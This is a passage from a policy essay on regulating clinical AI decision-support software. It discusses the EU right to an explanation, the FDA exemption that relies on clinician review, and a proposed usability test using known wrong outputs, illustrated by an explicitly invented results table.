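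The Act also contains a right to an explanation. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, describes it as a legal basis for patients to ask about AI-driven recommendations, but notes that the law doesn't define a meaningful explanation in clinical practice. Article 86 limits the right to certain decisions based on systems listed in an annex to the Act, which covers emergency triage but not medical devices in general.

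Patients may also have a claim under the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to information about the logic of decisions made solely by a machine. In most hospitals, a doctor formally makes the decision, so this right may not apply. Ankolekar observes that human oversight can therefore weaken a patient's claim to an explanation. If the doctor simply accepted the machine's answer, the patient may have no right to an explanation, even though the independent human judgement that the law assumes never took place.

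### Reasons to require disclosure anyway

These rules could be worthwhile even if doctors rarely notice a model's errors, because disclosure makes it easier to hold people responsible. Without a label, the doctor, the hospital and the software's maker could more easily blame one another. If the label on the chest infection software excludes patients on chemotherapy and a doctor still uses it for Ms Brandt, the doctor and the hospital have to explain why. If the label doesn't mention chemotherapy, the maker has to explain what it knew about such patients.

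Patients and outside experts can also challenge a model more easily when they know what it does. Publishing the kidney equations and the liver score's formula helped their critics do this. That is a reason to publish models, but it doesn't support the assumption that a patient's own doctor will find a model's faults.

Another defence of the exemption is that regulators and doctors have to divide the work. The FDA cannot examine every program that compares a patient with a guideline, and a doctor with enough time can read the guideline. The exemption lets the agency concentrate on image analysis and urgent alarms, which are much harder for doctors to check.

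None of this necessarily requires an explanation of each prediction. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether medicine needs explainable AI, and no trend towards one. The paper rejects the argument that a doctor who uses an unexplained model fails to do due diligence. It argues that a doctor can compare the patient with the people in the training data and judge how well the model was tested, much as doctors judge a drug trial.

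That is a better argument for publishing facts about a model's development than for displaying its weights. The argument still depends on the doctor making the comparison. Blackman and Veerapen show that a doctor could make that comparison for a black box, but they don't show how often doctors do.

### An opportunity to review is not error detection

The US exemption ensures that doctors can look at the basis of a recommendation, but it doesn't ensure that they do or that they notice errors. ONC's experience suggests that many clinicians never open such information, and the apartment experiments showed that people can miss a mistake even when all the relevant facts are on the screen.

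The objection is most serious for the US exemption, because a clinician's opportunity to review the model replaces FDA oversight. In the EU, systems that require human oversight must also meet requirements on accuracy and risk management. The FDA asks makers of exempt software to describe their test results but sets no minimum for them, so a poor model with an honest label could satisfy the fourth criterion.

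Abolishing the exemption would not fully solve this, because regulated software may also lack evidence about how doctors respond to its errors. Babic and colleagues point out that many devices have reached the market without a clinical trial.

### Testing users on known mistakes

A regulator could ask makers to show that the intended users catch wrong recommendations. The FDA says that some developers "may need to perform usability testing" to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion, but it does not say that the test should include wrong outputs. Without wrong outputs in the test, a maker could show that doctors find and understand the information, but not that it helps them reject a bad recommendation.

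ONC has moved in the other direction. National Law Review reports that HTI-5 replaces a requirement that developers test the safety of certain finished record systems with users. They will only have to attest that they followed a safety-focused design process.

A useful test would use cases with known outcomes. Researchers would choose the wrong outputs at random from the model's real mistakes, because the model's maker could pick obvious ones. The test should also include cases where the model wrongly gave no recommendation, since the FDA's definition of automation bias covers these too. One group of doctors would see only the recommendations, and another would also see the information that is supposed to let them review those recommendations.

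The table gives invented results for a model that is wrong for 10% of patients in practice. To get enough wrong outputs, the researchers set up the test so that the model was wrong in a quarter of the cases.

| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that doctors missed | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Right outputs that doctors overrode | 15 of 300 | 30 of 300 |
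| Wrong decisions in the test | 75 of 400 | 70 of 400 |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 patients in practice | 105 | 130 |

The disclosures helped doctors catch more errors and slightly reduced wrong decisions in the test. In practice they would increase wrong decisions, because the model would be right much more often than in the test, and doctors would override right outputs twice as often with the disclosures as without them. If the model is wrong for 100 of 1,000 patients, doctors who see the disclosures would be expected to make 130 wrong decisions, 40 by accepting wrong outputs (40% of 100) and 90 by overriding right ones (10% of 900). A regulator would therefore need to know how often doctors accept wrong outputs and how often they override right ones, and to weight both rates by how often the model is wrong in real use.

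It would also have to weigh the harms. Per 1,000 patients, the disclosures prevent 20 missed errors but cause 45 wrongful overrides, so they do more good than harm only if a missed error is more than 2.25 times as bad as a wrongful override. For Ms Brandt's score, where a missed error can kill and a wrongful override usually means an unnecessary night in hospital, the disclosures would probably be worthwhile.

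Testing doctors on 100 wrong outputs could be enough to reject a claim that they catch nearly all the errors. If they caught 60, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 50% to 69%, or somewhat wider if the same few doctors made many of the decisions. Even a good result would not guarantee the same performance in a busy clinic.

Requiring such a test for every calculator could drive out small developers and free tools. A regulator could limit it to software whose mistakes might cause serious harm, or accept one test for several products with the same kind of display and users. London would go further and ask for a trial of patients' outcomes. The smaller test checks the exemption's assumption more directly, and a company whose product failed it could still seek FDA approval for the product as an ordinary medical device.
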